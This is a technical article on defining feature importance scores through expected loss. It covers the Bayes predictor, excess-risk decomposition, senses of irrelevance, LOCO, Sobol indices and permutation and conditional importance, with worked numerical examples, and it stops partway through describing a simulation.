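# Defining feature importance by expected loss: definitions, guarantees and limits

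## Risk, predictors and the different meanings of importance

A feature importance score is a number meant to express how much an input, or feature, of a predictive model matters. A hospital that predicts readmission from age, blood pressure and two hundred laboratory values may want to know which measurements the predictions depend on. A geneticist who predicts a disease from gene activity may want a short list of genes to study next. Both can score every feature with a few lines of code, using any of a dozen methods, but the methods often disagree. Some of the disagreement is estimation error, but much of it arises because the methods measure different things, and because most of them came into use as procedures without a definition of the quantity they estimate.

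*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) described one of the best-known procedures for measuring a variable's importance. It applies to a model made of many decision trees that vote on the answer, each trained on a random resample of the data that leaves some examples out. The procedure shuffles the values of one variable among each tree's left-out examples, runs them through the tree again and reports the percentage rise in misclassification. On a set of diabetes data, variable 2 had by far the largest rise, followed by variables 8 and 6. But a forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Using all the variables gave 23.1%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. Two identical variables would show the same rise in error under shuffling, though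 either is useless once the other is in the model.

Whether variable 8 is important depends on what the score should estimate. The 2001 paper, which describes its approach as "only a beginning", explains how to compute the score but not what quantity it estimates. Later work defined such quantities. Building on a 2018 theoretical framework by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) defines a score of this kind as the difference between two expected losses, one with the feature intact and one with random values in its place. Defined this way, the score has a true value, so the error of an estimate can be measured.

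### Loss, risk and the best possible predictor

A loss function L puts a price on a wrong prediction. Squared loss, the usual choice for numerical outcomes, charges (Y − f(X))² when a predictor f sees the features X and the outcome turns out to be Y. The risk of f is its expected loss on new data from the population:

R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]

Analysts cannot compute the risk exactly because they do not know the population distribution. They can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a sample. It is an unbiased estimate of the risk on fresh data, but it is usually too low on the training data because the model was fitted to those examples.

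The Bayes predictor has the lowest possible risk given the available features. Its name comes from decision theory and implies no prior beliefs about the model. For each x, it gives the prediction with the smallest expected loss, so its form depends on the loss. Under squared loss it is the conditional mean, E[Y | X]. Under absolute loss it is the conditional median (*A Bayesian Perspective of Statistical Machine Learning for Big Data*, 2018). The Bayes predictor's risk is seldom zero, since outcomes vary even among cases with identical features.

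A small example makes these quantities concrete. Let X1 and X2 be standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.8, and let

Y = X1 + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both features. The loss is squared loss. Predictor A is x1. It is the Bayes predictor, and its risk is 1, the variance of the noise. Predictor B is (x1 + x2)/2. Its error is (X1 − X2)/2 plus the noise; the difference X1 − X2 has variance 1 + 1 − 2(0.8) = 0.4, a quarter of that is 0.1, and so B has risk 1.1. A predictor that ignores both features can do no better than the constant 0, with risk 2.

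B is a decent model that removes nine tenths of the one unit of risk that the features can remove. Whether X2 is important depends on how we define importance, even though everything about this population is known. X2's correlation with Y is 0.8/√2, about 0.57, and most analysts who saw that in a scatterplot would keep the variable. But the equation for Y does not contain X2. Predictor A ignores it, and predictor B gives it half the weight.

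### Where a trained predictor's extra risk comes from

Learning methods do not search through all functions. They search a hypothesis class, such as the linear functions or the neural networks of one architecture, and they search it with limited data and limited computing time. Excess risk is the risk of the trained predictor minus the risk of the Bayes predictor, and it has a part for each of these limits. Write b for the Bayes predictor, g for the predictor in the class with the lowest risk, h for the one with the lowest empirical risk, and f for whatever training actually returns. Then

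R(f) − R(b) = (R(g) − R(b)) + (R(h) − R(g)) + (R(f) − R(h))

The three brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) uses the classical split into the first two to describe underfitting, where a small class has a large approximation error, and overfitting, where a large class has a large estimation error. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term and averaged each term over the random choice of training data. They argued that the empirical risk only approximates the risk, so minimising it to many decimals wastes effort. When computing time is the limiting factor, a less precise optimiser that processes more examples can reach a lower risk.

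Predictor B has an excess risk of 0.1, but we cannot tell from that figure alone which of the three errors produced it. Suppose the class contains only predictors of the form c(x1 + x2). The best value of c is 1/2, so B is the best predictor in the class and the whole 0.1 is approximation error.

If the class instead contains every weighted sum of x1 and x2, it contains A, so approximation error is zero. With unlimited data, estimation error is zero too. Gradient descent can still end close to B. Starting from zero weights, a single step of size 1/1.8 on half the squared loss gives about 0.56x1 + 0.44x2, with an excess risk of 0.08, all of it optimisation error. The first step moves each weight in proportion to the feature's covariance with Y, which is 1 for X1 and 0.8 for X2, and only later steps bring the weight on X2 back towards 0. With 100 examples and exact least squares, the weights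 scatter around 1 and 0, and the expected excess risk is about 0.02, all of it estimation error. A feature can therefore have weight in a model because the class requires it, because training stopped early, or because of chance variation in the sample.

Recent theory of deep networks keeps the same three sources of error but measures them differently. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) define optimisation error on the empirical risk, as the gap between the training loss the algorithm reached and the lowest training loss in the class. Their statistical term is twice the largest gap between risk and empirical risk anywhere in the class. The terms then sum to an upper bound on excess risk rather than to the excess risk itself. This is useful in proofs because a theorist can bound each term separately. In the 2007 version the terms add up exactly, but the optimisation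 term can be negative because a model that stopped training early sometimes has lower risk than the empirical minimiser.

Many importance scores are defined in terms of the best attainable predictor but estimated from trained ones. LOCO importance, for instance, is the best risk attainable without a feature minus the best risk attainable with it. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that the error of the usual LOCO estimate equals the excess risk of the model trained without the feature minus the excess risk of the model trained with it, up to sampling noise that shrinks like 1/√n. Two mediocre models can therefore give an accurate score if their excess risks are similar, but nothing guarantees that they will be.

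### Four choices behind a risk-based score

Every risk-based score compares a risk with the feature to a risk without it. That phrase leaves four things open.

A feature's importance depends partly on the loss. Suppose a drug leaves patients' average blood pressure unchanged but makes it more variable. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the conditional mean, which the drug does not change, so knowing who took it does not lower the risk. Under a loss that scores the whole predicted distribution, such as the negative log-likelihood, the same knowledge would lower the risk. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) includes a case of this kind in its simulations, with paired features of which one shifts the mean of Y and the other changes only its variance. The paper classes the variance feature as irrelevant to squared-loss risk, although Y depends on it.

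Importance also depends on which predictor's risk is measured. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) distinguish the predictive power that a given model draws from a set of features from the power that an optimal model could draw from them. An auditor signing off a deployed credit model needs the first, while a scientist deciding whether a blood test is worth its cost needs something closer to the second. In the running example, any score computed on one fixed model has to treat X2 differently for A and B, because A does not contain x2. A score based on the best attainable risk is the same whichever of the two models the analyst trained.

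A function of two inputs can't be evaluated with only one, so an analyst who wants to remove a feature has to retrain the model without it or replace its values. The simplest replacement is the feature's mean. Permutation importance uses independent draws from the feature's own distribution, which shuffling the column approximates. Conditional importance draws the replacements given the other features, which preserves correlations. Covert and colleagues average the model's predictions over that conditional distribution instead of drawing single values. The two kinds of draw are equivalent when the features are independent, but they differ when the correlation is 0.8. An independent draw may then pair x1 = 2 with x2 = −2, even though X2 has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6 when X1 is 2, which puts −2 six standard deviations below the mean. Such a pair almost never occurs in real data, so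 training does little to constrain a flexible model's output at that point.

The last choice is how to credit features that share information or only work together. Let X1 and X2 now be two fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let Y = X1 XOR X2 (exclusive-or: 1 if the coins differ, 0 if they agree). Under squared loss the best constant prediction is 1/2, with risk 0.25. Knowing one coin leaves the risk at 0.25, and knowing both reduces it to 0. Removing either coin from the full set therefore raises the risk by 0.25, so the two removal scores sum to 0.5, twice the total reduction in risk. Adding either coin to an empty set doesn't change the risk, so scores based on adding one feature sum to 0. Removal scores can also be too low when features are duplicated. Covert and colleagues point out that two perfectly correlated features with a lot of predictive power both look unimportant when removed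 one at a time. If the scores have to add up to the model's total gain in accuracy, we need a rule for dividing that gain among the features. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added.

### Five senses of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues start with what it means for a feature not to matter at all, which is easier to agree on than how much a feature matters. They define five kinds of irrelevance, each in terms of the population or the predictor rather than an algorithm.

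| Sense | The feature is irrelevant when | The verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal statistical | Y is independent of the feature on its own | The joint distribution of the feature and Y |
| Conditional statistical | Y is independent of the feature given all the other features | The joint distribution, including which other features the data contain |
| Risk-based | The best attainable risk is the same with and without it | The joint distribution, the loss and the hypothesis class |
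| Functional | Changing this input alone never changes the predictor's output | The predictor only |
| Causal | Setting the feature to one value or another leaves the distribution of Y the same | What happens under intervention |

The exclusive-or example shows how marginal and conditional relevance can differ. Learning X1 alone leaves Y a fair coin flip, so X1 is marginally irrelevant, but it is highly relevant conditionally because it determines Y exactly once X2 is known. Screening features one at a time by their association with the outcome would therefore discard both features. Such a screen can also miss suppressor variables, which improve a prediction by removing noise from another feature. The running example shows the opposite mismatch: X2 is clearly associated with Y but independent of it given X1. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a feature is independent of all the others,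 conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, and they use exclusive-or to show that the converse fails.

Risk-based irrelevance matches conditional irrelevance under two conditions. The loss must be one that only the true conditional distribution minimises (a "strictly proper scoring rule"), and the hypothesis class must be rich enough to contain that distribution, including a version that omits the feature whenever it is superfluous. Squared loss fails the first condition, as the blood-pressure case showed. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate the second with X1 uniform between −1 and 1, X2 = X1², and Y = X2. Given X1, X2 adds no information. But if the class contains only linear functions, the best predictor without X2 is the constant 1/3, and the risk rises from 0 to 4/45 (about 0.09) because a linear function cannot square X1. An engineered feature may score highly for the same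 reason, in which case a more flexible model would make it redundant.

Functional irrelevance depends only on the formula. If X2 is an exact copy of X1 and Y = X1, the predictors x1 and (x1 + x2)/2 give identical outputs on every case that can occur, so no data from this population could distinguish them. Yet only the second uses X2. Raskutti and colleagues show that the functional and conditional senses coincide when Y equals f(X) with no noise, the other features do not determine the feature in question, and f is reasonably smooth. Few measured outcomes meet the no-noise condition.

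A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to a different value would not change the outcome. In a chain where X causes M and M causes Y, X is conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information about Y once M is known, but changing X still changes Y. In an experiment that randomises the feature, marginal and causal irrelevance agree because randomisation removes confounding between the feature and the outcome.

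Exclusive-or is awkward here too. If we set X1 by hand and leave X2 a fair coin, Y is a fair coin whichever value we choose. By the definition in the table, X1 is therefore causally irrelevant, even though flipping it with X2 held fixed always flips Y. In the summary of their simulations, Raskutti and colleagues list the features of an exclusive-or mechanism as causally relevant. That conflicts with their definition and with their result on randomisation, but it fits a different notion of cause, which holds the other coin fixed. The slip does little harm to the framework, but it shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings of "causal".

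These definitions specify only when importance is zero. Two measures can agree on which features are irrelevant and still rank the rest in opposite orders, so the size of importance needs its own definition. Data cannot always show even whether importance is zero. In the running example, whether X2 is causally relevant depends on why its correlation with X1 is 0.8. Suppose that the equation for Y describes a real mechanism. Setting X2 by hand then changes Y, through X1, if X2 drives X1, but has no effect on Y if X1 drives X2 or some third quantity drives both. The joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y is the same in all three cases.

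## How much accuracy is lost when a feature is unavailable

Of the five senses of irrelevance, the risk-based one extends most directly to a measure of size, namely the rise in the best attainable risk when the feature is missing. Write R* for the lowest risk that any predictor can reach with all the features, and R*(−j) for the lowest risk that any predictor can reach without feature j. The LOCO importance of feature j (leave one covariate out, "covariate" being a statistician's word for a feature) is

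LOCO(j) = R*(−j) − R*

It is never negative, because every predictor that does without feature j is still available when we have it.

In the running example, the Bayes predictor is x1 and R* is 1. Removing X2 leaves the risk at 1, so X2 scores 0. Without X1, the best prediction is E[X1 | X2] = 0.8x2. X1 varies around that value with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the risk rises to 1.36 and X1 scores 0.36.

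We can also restrict the definition to a hypothesis class, by taking R* as the lowest risk in the class and R*(−j) as the lowest risk among predictors that do not use feature j. Raskutti and colleagues assume that the predictors that do not use feature j belong to the class. Without this assumption, importance can be negative. For example, the best member of the class c(x1 + x2) is B, with risk 1.1. There are two ways to exclude X2, and neither gives a value that is very informative about X2. If an analyst deletes X2 and fits predictors of the form c·x1, the lowest risk is 1, so X2 has an importance of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. If the analyst instead keeps only the members of the original class that ignore x2, the only candidate is the constant 0, which has risk 2, so X2 has an importance of 2 − 1.1 = 0.9.

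### From two fitted models to a population quantity

Lei and colleagues introduced LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), a paper mainly about prediction intervals. Their procedure splits the data in half. On the first half, the analyst uses the same learning method to fit a full model with all the features and a reduced model without feature j. On the second half, the analyst subtracts the full model's absolute error on each example from the reduced model's. The score is the mean or median of these differences. The median tends to be more stable, since a few very large errors can dominate the mean.

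In a test on 200 simulated examples with 500 independent features, only five of which affected the outcome, the lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero) kept 17 features: the right five and twelve irrelevant ones. After refitting without each feature in turn, the intervals for the rise in error lay well above zero for the five relevant features and around zero for the other twelve. Independent features are the easy case for this method because no feature can substitute for another.

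Lei and colleagues estimate the difference in expected error between the two models fitted to the first half of the data, rather than R*(−j) − R*. This difference can be negative, and it depends on how the data are split. The 2016 method gives inference for the population quantity, as Raskutti and colleagues say it does, only when both fitted models are close to the best attainable. Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell extended the approach to several features at once in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016). They also noted that a method that selects features may select a quite different set after feature j is deleted, so the two models can differ by much more than that feature.

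Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, made the population quantity the target of inference, because a score tied to one algorithm can rate a valuable feature as unimportant if the algorithm makes little use of it. They define the importance of a feature or group of features as the difference in predictiveness between the best possible predictor using all features and the best possible predictor without that feature or group. Predictiveness can be R² (the share of the variance of Y that the predictor explains), a rescaled log-likelihood, classification accuracy or the AUC (the probability that a random positive case receives a higher prediction than a random negative one). In the running example, where Y has variance 2, removing X1 lowers R² from 0.5 to 0.32, so the importance of X1 on this scale is 0.18.

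The analyst still fits two models, but now uses them to estimate the two best predictors, so flexible, well-tuned learners are preferable. Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the data into K parts, fits both models on all but one part, measures their predictiveness on the part left out, and averages the results over K rounds, leaving out a different part each time. They also derive confidence intervals, which require additional conditions.

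The framework extends beyond prediction. For example, f can be a rule that assigns each patient a treatment, with its value measured by the average outcome if everyone followed it. A patient characteristic is then important only to the extent that knowing it improves treatment choices. Age could strongly predict survival and still have zero importance if the same drug is best at every age.

In *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three targets: one fitted model, a learning method trained on samples of a given size, and the true relationship between features and outcome. Refitting with a fixed learner targets the learning method. To target the true relationship, they suggest searching over many model classes and settings or combining several kinds of model. They also recommend repeating each refit when training is random,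 which increases the number of models to train. A hospital with 202 measurements, using ten folds and five repeats, would train 203 × 50 = 10,150 models.

### The total Sobol index

Under squared loss, LOCO has a second form that does not mention risk. Write μ for E[Y | X], the best prediction with all the features, and m for E[Y | X without j], the best prediction without feature j. Then

Y − m = (Y − μ) + (μ − m)

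Square both sides and take expectations. The cross term vanishes because Y − μ has mean zero given all the features. The left side becomes R*(−j) and the first term on the right becomes R*, so the score is E[(μ − m)²]. And since m is the average of μ over the values that feature j takes when the others are fixed, this is an average conditional variance:

LOCO(j) = E[Var(E[Y | X] | X without j)]

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance* that this quantity was already known as the upper or total Sobol index. Sobol indices come from the study of computer simulations, where engineers want to know which uncertain inputs account for the variation in the output. They usually divide the index by the variance of the output. In the running example, the output is μ = X1, which has variance 1, so the normalised index is still 0.36. Dividing by the variance of Y instead gives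 the 0.18 found above. Scores from different papers may therefore be on different scales even when they have the same definition.

The formula measures how much the best prediction varies among cases that agree on every other feature, averaged over all such groups of cases. In the exclusive-or example, fixing one coin leaves a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the variance is 0.25, the same as the removal score. The index is called "total" because each feature gets full credit for every interaction it takes part in. Its counterpart, the first-order index, measures the drop in risk when feature j is the only feature available. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a refitting score of this kind, called leave-one-covariate-in, on which both coins score 0.

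When the features are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, but this need not hold when they are correlated. For example, X2 reduces the risk by 0.64 when it is the only feature, but by nothing when it is added to X1.

### What a score of zero rules out

By the identity above, a score of zero under squared loss means that E[Y | X] and E[Y | X without j] are equal with probability one. The feature may still change other aspects of Y's distribution, as the blood-pressure drug did. However, Ewald and colleagues prove that a positive score implies conditional dependence, provided that both models are optimal.

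A zero score implies conditional independence only when the predictor outputs a whole distribution for Y and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the negative log-likelihood.

If Y is independent of feature j given the other features, then P(Y | X) and P(Y | X without j) are the same distribution, so the best predictor does not use feature j. That predictor is still available after the feature is removed, so the score is zero.

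For the converse, assume that the score is zero. Then the best predictor without feature j, P(Y | X without j), has the same risk as P(Y | X). A strictly proper rule has only one minimiser, apart from differences on cases of probability zero, so the two distributions are the same, which means that Y is independent of feature j given the other features.

If we search a restricted class of predictors, the class must contain both P(Y | X) and P(Y | X without j). Raskutti and colleagues assume only that it contains P(Y | X), and add that whenever the risks with and without feature j are equal, some version of the best predictor doesn't use feature j. This nearly assumes the conclusion, and it is simpler to require from the start that the class also contain P(Y | X without j).

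Weaker losses rule out less:

| Loss | What a score of zero means, apart from ties |
|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | The feature does not change the conditional distribution of Y |
| Squared loss | The feature does not change the conditional mean |
| Absolute loss | The feature does not change the conditional median |
| Classification error | The feature does not change which class is most probable |

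Suppose a blood marker divides patients into two equal groups, with recovery rates of 60% and 90%. With or without the marker, the best classifier predicts recovery for everyone and is right 75% of the time. The marker therefore has zero importance when measured by accuracy, though few doctors would call it irrelevant. Under squared loss, using the marker lowers the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.165.

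A poor hypothesis class can make a feature's importance score too high or too low. In the quadratic example, where X2 and Y both equal X1², both features score 0 over all predictors because either one determines Y. Among linear predictors, however, X2 scores 4/45, the variance of X1², because X1 and X1² have zero covariance and the best linear predictor using X1 alone is therefore constant. If X2 is removed from the data, X1 scores 4/45 over all predictors because it determines Y exactly, but 0 among linear predictors because the best one is still constant.

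These conditions are hard to check on real data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest with default settings on 731 days of bicycle rentals, and it explained 90% of the variance. They conclude from the nonzero LOCO scores that temperature, season and other features are each associated with rentals given all the remaining features. That conclusion is very plausible, but their theorem is about optimal models, and a difference in loss between two imperfect forests can also come from how well each one was trained.

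### When features carry the same information

The main objection to LOCO is that redundant features can each score near zero even when they matter a great deal together. Let Z be standard normal and let Y be Z plus noise of variance 1. The data contain two measurements of Z, each with an independent error of variance 0.01. The best risk is about 1.005 with both measurements, about 1.010 with either one alone, and 2 with neither. Each measurement therefore scores 0.005, although losing both would raise the risk by 0.995. An analyst who dropped every feature with a score near zero would lose all the predictive information in the data.

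*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) objects on these grounds that LOCO captures only each variable's own contribution and misses the high utility of the group. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the effect correlation distortion. In a linear model with weight β on feature j, they show that

LOCO(j) = β² · E[(Xj − E[Xj | X without j])²]

The second factor is the part of the feature that the others cannot predict. For X1 in the running example, the product is 1 × 0.36. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the product would be 0.02, even though the equation for Y would be the same. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes this sensitivity to retraining, because a refitted model can shift weight onto the remaining correlated features. The paper does not recommend one notion of importance over another.

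A simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows how easily a small score can be mistaken for zero. X3 and X5 are independent standard normal features, X4 is X3 plus noise, and Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise. Both noise terms have standard deviation 0.1, if the notation is read in the way that fits the reported test error. Ewald and colleagues list X5 as the only feature associated with Y given all the others. But X4 is too, because it is in the equation for Y and X3 does not fully determine it. The total Sobol index is 0.02 for X4 and 2.01 for X5, so X4 is barely visible on a chart scaled to the largest score. Yet losing X4 would triple the best attainable risk, from 0.01 to 0.03.

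Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that the low scores are correct in the sense that dropping one of two perfectly correlated features doesn't reduce accuracy. For a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a second, nearly identical blood test, 0.005 is the right number, but only while the first test stays. Removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal avoids dropping both tests because each scored low, but it requires another round of refits and an arbitrary choice of which test to remove first.

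Removing correlated features together gives the pair of measurements its full score of 0.995. Williamson and colleagues allow for groups in their definition, and Burk and colleagues implement the idea as leave-one-group-out. But someone has to choose the groups, and a group's score does not show which of its members matter. Correlated features also seldom form cleanly separate groups, so a feature outside the group may still substitute for those removed.

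Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, consider changing the estimand. Their simplest version drops the features whose correlation with feature j exceeds a threshold, 0.5 in their examples, and then computes LOCO on the rest. They describe this as somewhat ad hoc, and the running example shows why, since X2's score depends on the threshold. At 0.5, X2 scores 0.64 because the only feature that could substitute for it has been dropped. At 0.9, that feature would stay and X2 would score 0 again.

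Their main proposal, decorrelated importance, is the LOCO score that feature j would have if it were independent of the other features, with its own distribution and Y's dependence on the features unchanged. For a linear model under squared loss, this is β² times the feature's variance, whatever the correlations. X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0, which matches the equation for Y.

The decorrelated score is hard to estimate because it averages over pairs such as x1 = 2 with x2 = −2, which the data almost never contain. The estimate therefore depends on how the fitted model extrapolates. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, the score is not well defined, because the predictors x1 and (x1 + x2)/2 make identical predictions on the data but give X2 scores of 0 and 0.25 (for variance 1).

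To make estimation easier, the 2021 paper restricts the form of the conditional mean, for instance to a linear term in feature j plus an arbitrary function of the other features. This restriction can change the score. For exclusive-or, the best linear term is zero, so the score is 0 instead of 0.25 unless the model also includes products of features, as another version in the paper does.

By 2023 Verdinelli and Wasserman were calling the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommending a milder one, which divides LOCO by the second factor in the formula above. In a linear model, this leaves β². The result is no longer a loss in accuracy, and it changes if someone converts the feature from metres to centimetres. For near-copies, it is also the ratio of two very small numbers that the analyst has to estimate.

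| Score under squared loss | X1 in the running example | X2 in the running example | Each of the two near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.36 | 0 | 0.005 |
| LOCO after dropping features with correlation above 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Decorrelated importance | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| LOCO divided by the unpredictable variance of the feature | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Even the corrected scores for the near-copies depend on how many copies there are. With two copies, the best predictor gives each a weight of about one half, so each scores about a quarter, the square of its weight. A single measurement would score nearly 1. The Shapley value is another way to handle redundancy.

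### Strong and weak relevance

Ron Kohavi and George John drew the distinction behind this dispute in *Wrappers for Feature Subset Selection* (1997). They call a feature strongly relevant if Y depends on it given all the other features. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but Y depends on it given some subset of the others, possibly the empty set. Any other feature is irrelevant.

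One example has five binary features. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, the eight possible combinations are equally likely, and Y is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2. X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because each can replace the other, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. Under squared loss, X1 has a LOCO score of 0.25 and the other four features score 0. Removing X2 and X4 together raises the expected loss by 0.25, whereas removing X3 and X5 together leaves it unchanged.

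So with a strictly proper loss and a rich enough class, LOCO is positive for exactly the strongly relevant features, and it cannot separate weakly relevant features from irrelevant ones. X2 in the running example is weakly relevant. Finding such features in general requires comparing risks with and without each feature across subsets of the others, and with p features there are 2^(p−1) such subsets for each one. Kohavi and John also noticed that the hypothesis class matters. A feature that always equals 1 is irrelevant by their definitions, but a linear classifier without an intercept may need it.

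*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* states that LOCO helps identify the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that suffices for optimal prediction. This works if every combination of feature values can occur, because the strongly relevant features then form such a set. It fails when some features determine others. In the 1997 example, only X1 is strongly relevant, and X1 alone predicts Y no better than a coin flip. The smallest sufficient sets are {X1, X2} and {X1, X4}, and the LOCO scores of the single features identify neither.

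## How much a fitted model relies on a feature

LOCO compares two predictors, each the best available for its own set of features, so it does not measure how heavily either one uses a feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) explains that comparing two fits describes the fitting algorithm that produced both, and uses the term "model reliance" for a score that holds one predictor fixed. In the running example, X2 has a LOCO importance of 0, but predictor B, which is (x1 + x2)/2, gives it half the weight, so B's predictions will get worse if the instrument that measures X2 breaks.

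### Two ways to replace a feature's values

Permutation importance (PFI) and conditional importance (CFI) leave the predictor f alone and change its input. Write X(j→Z) for the features with the value of feature j replaced by Z. Both scores have the form

E[L(f(X(j→Z)), Y)] − E[L(f(X), Y)]

and they differ only in where Z comes from. For PFI, Z is an independent draw from feature j's own distribution, so it has no connection with the outcome or the other features. For CFI, Z is a draw from feature j's distribution given the other features, made without using Y.

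Estimating PFI takes four steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss on data that it was not trained on.
2. Shuffle the column of feature j, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, repeat with new shuffles, and average the differences.

Fisher and colleagues pair each row's value of the feature with every other row's outcome and remaining features, instead of shuffling the values at random. This makes the estimate of the loss under replacement unbiased, but 1,000 rows require 999,000 predictions. Their version that needs fewer predictions splits the sample in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves.

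The second step differs for CFI because the analyst has to model the feature's distribution given the other features. Burk and colleagues offer several methods. Assuming a multivariate normal distribution is fast but works only for continuous features, while tree-based samplers also work for categorical ones.

In the running example, if an independent Z replaces X2, B's error is (X1 − Z)/2 plus the noise, and the variance of this error is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. B's risk on intact data is 1.1, so the PFI of X2 for B is 0.4. Predictor A, which is x1, does not use X2, so X2 has a PFI of 0 for A.

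| Predictor | PFI of X1 | CFI of X1 | PFI of X2 | CFI of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | 2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |

The CFI of X2 is 0 even for B. CFI replaces X2 with a value drawn from its distribution given X1, and X2 is independent of Y given X1. The altered data therefore have the same joint distribution as the original data, so every predictor has the same risk on both.

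A nonzero CFI implies that Y depends on the feature given all the others, even if the model is poor. Ewald and colleagues state this as a theorem, which requires only that the feature is drawn correctly from its distribution given the others. Their corresponding result for LOCO requires two optimal models. A zero CFI is weaker evidence that Y does not depend on the feature given the others, since the model may ignore it even if it is useful.

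Correct draws can be hard to get. Suppose the analyst uses a normal distribution for X2 given X1 but assumes a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.8. B's risk on the altered data is then 1.15, and X2 appears to have a CFI of 0.05.

A nonzero PFI doesn't imply that the feature is related to the outcome. In an example by Ewald and colleagues, Y and X1 are independent standard normal variables, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model is x1 − x2. This model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. Replacing X1 stops the terms from cancelling, and the risk rises from 1 to 3.

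In their simulation, a linear model with interactions similarly learned the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 for two nearly identical features unrelated to Y. Shuffling either feature raises the squared error by about 0.26 through that term alone, roughly 25 times the model's test error of 0.0103. This accurately describes the model, which would fail if one of the two columns were corrupted.

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) generalises both kinds of draw. The analyst chooses a set G of variables and draws the replacement given G. An empty G gives PFI, and a G containing all the other features gives CFI. G can also include variables that were not available when the model was trained. Suppose one such variable, W, has a correlation of 0.6 with X1, is jointly normal with it, and is independent of the noise in Y. Under A, the importance of X1 relative to W is 2(1 − 0.6²)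 = 1.28, between the CFI of 0.72 and the PFI of 2. A lender could use this method to measure how much a credit model relies on postcode beyond what postcode reveals about an applicant's ethnicity, even if ethnicity was never an input to the model.

### The factor of two

Under predictor A, the CFI of X1 is 0.72, twice its LOCO importance of 0.36. The LOCO value is the variance of X1 around the best guess from X2, which is the mean 0.8x2. CFI is larger because it uses a fresh random draw instead of the mean. The draw's deviation from 0.8x2 is independent of X1's and has the same variance, so the two variances add up to 0.72.

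The same argument works for any Bayes predictor under squared loss. Write μ(X) for E[Y | X], as before. Given the other features, μ(X) and μ(X(j→Z)) are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected square of their difference is twice their variance. LOCO is the average of that variance, hence

CFI(j) = 2 · LOCO(j)

The factor disappears if we average the predictions over many draws before computing the loss. It also may not hold for other predictors. In the running example, the CFI of X1 is 0.72 times the predictor's weight on x1, so B's value of 0.36 happens to equal the LOCO importance.

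PFI has a factor of two for the same reason. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that in a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected rise in squared error per example is 2β² times the feature's variance, where β is its weight. This holds however strongly the feature correlates with the others. The formula gives 2 for X1 under A. For X2 under B it would give 0.5, but the actual value is 0.4, because B is not the least-squares fit to both features and its errors are still correlated with X2.

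A second theorem in the same paper shows that, in linear models, CFI is again twice the score from dropping the feature and retraining. As printed, the theorem also applies the factor of two to scores that retrain the model after scrambling the feature. This looks like a mistake, because a retrained linear model gives a scrambled column almost no weight and so should perform about as well as a model without the column.

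### Inputs that do not occur

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates implausible inputs, such as the earlier pair x1 = 2 and x2 = −2. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The model's untested predictions for such cases can determine the score.

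A variant of predictor A shows how large the effect can be. Predictor C equals x1, plus 100 when x1 is above 2 and x2 is below −2. With a correlation of 0.8, fewer than 2 pairs in 10 billion meet that condition, so C's excess risk is below 0.000002 and no realistic test set would distinguish it from A. After shuffling, about 1 pair in 1,900 meets the condition. The PFI of X2 is therefore about 5.2 under C and 0 under A.

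Hooker and Mentch found the same problem in ordinary models. In their main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Five features had weight 1, and the others had weights 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Two of the features with weight 1 were correlated with each other, and the rest were independent. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples and ranked the features by permutation importance.

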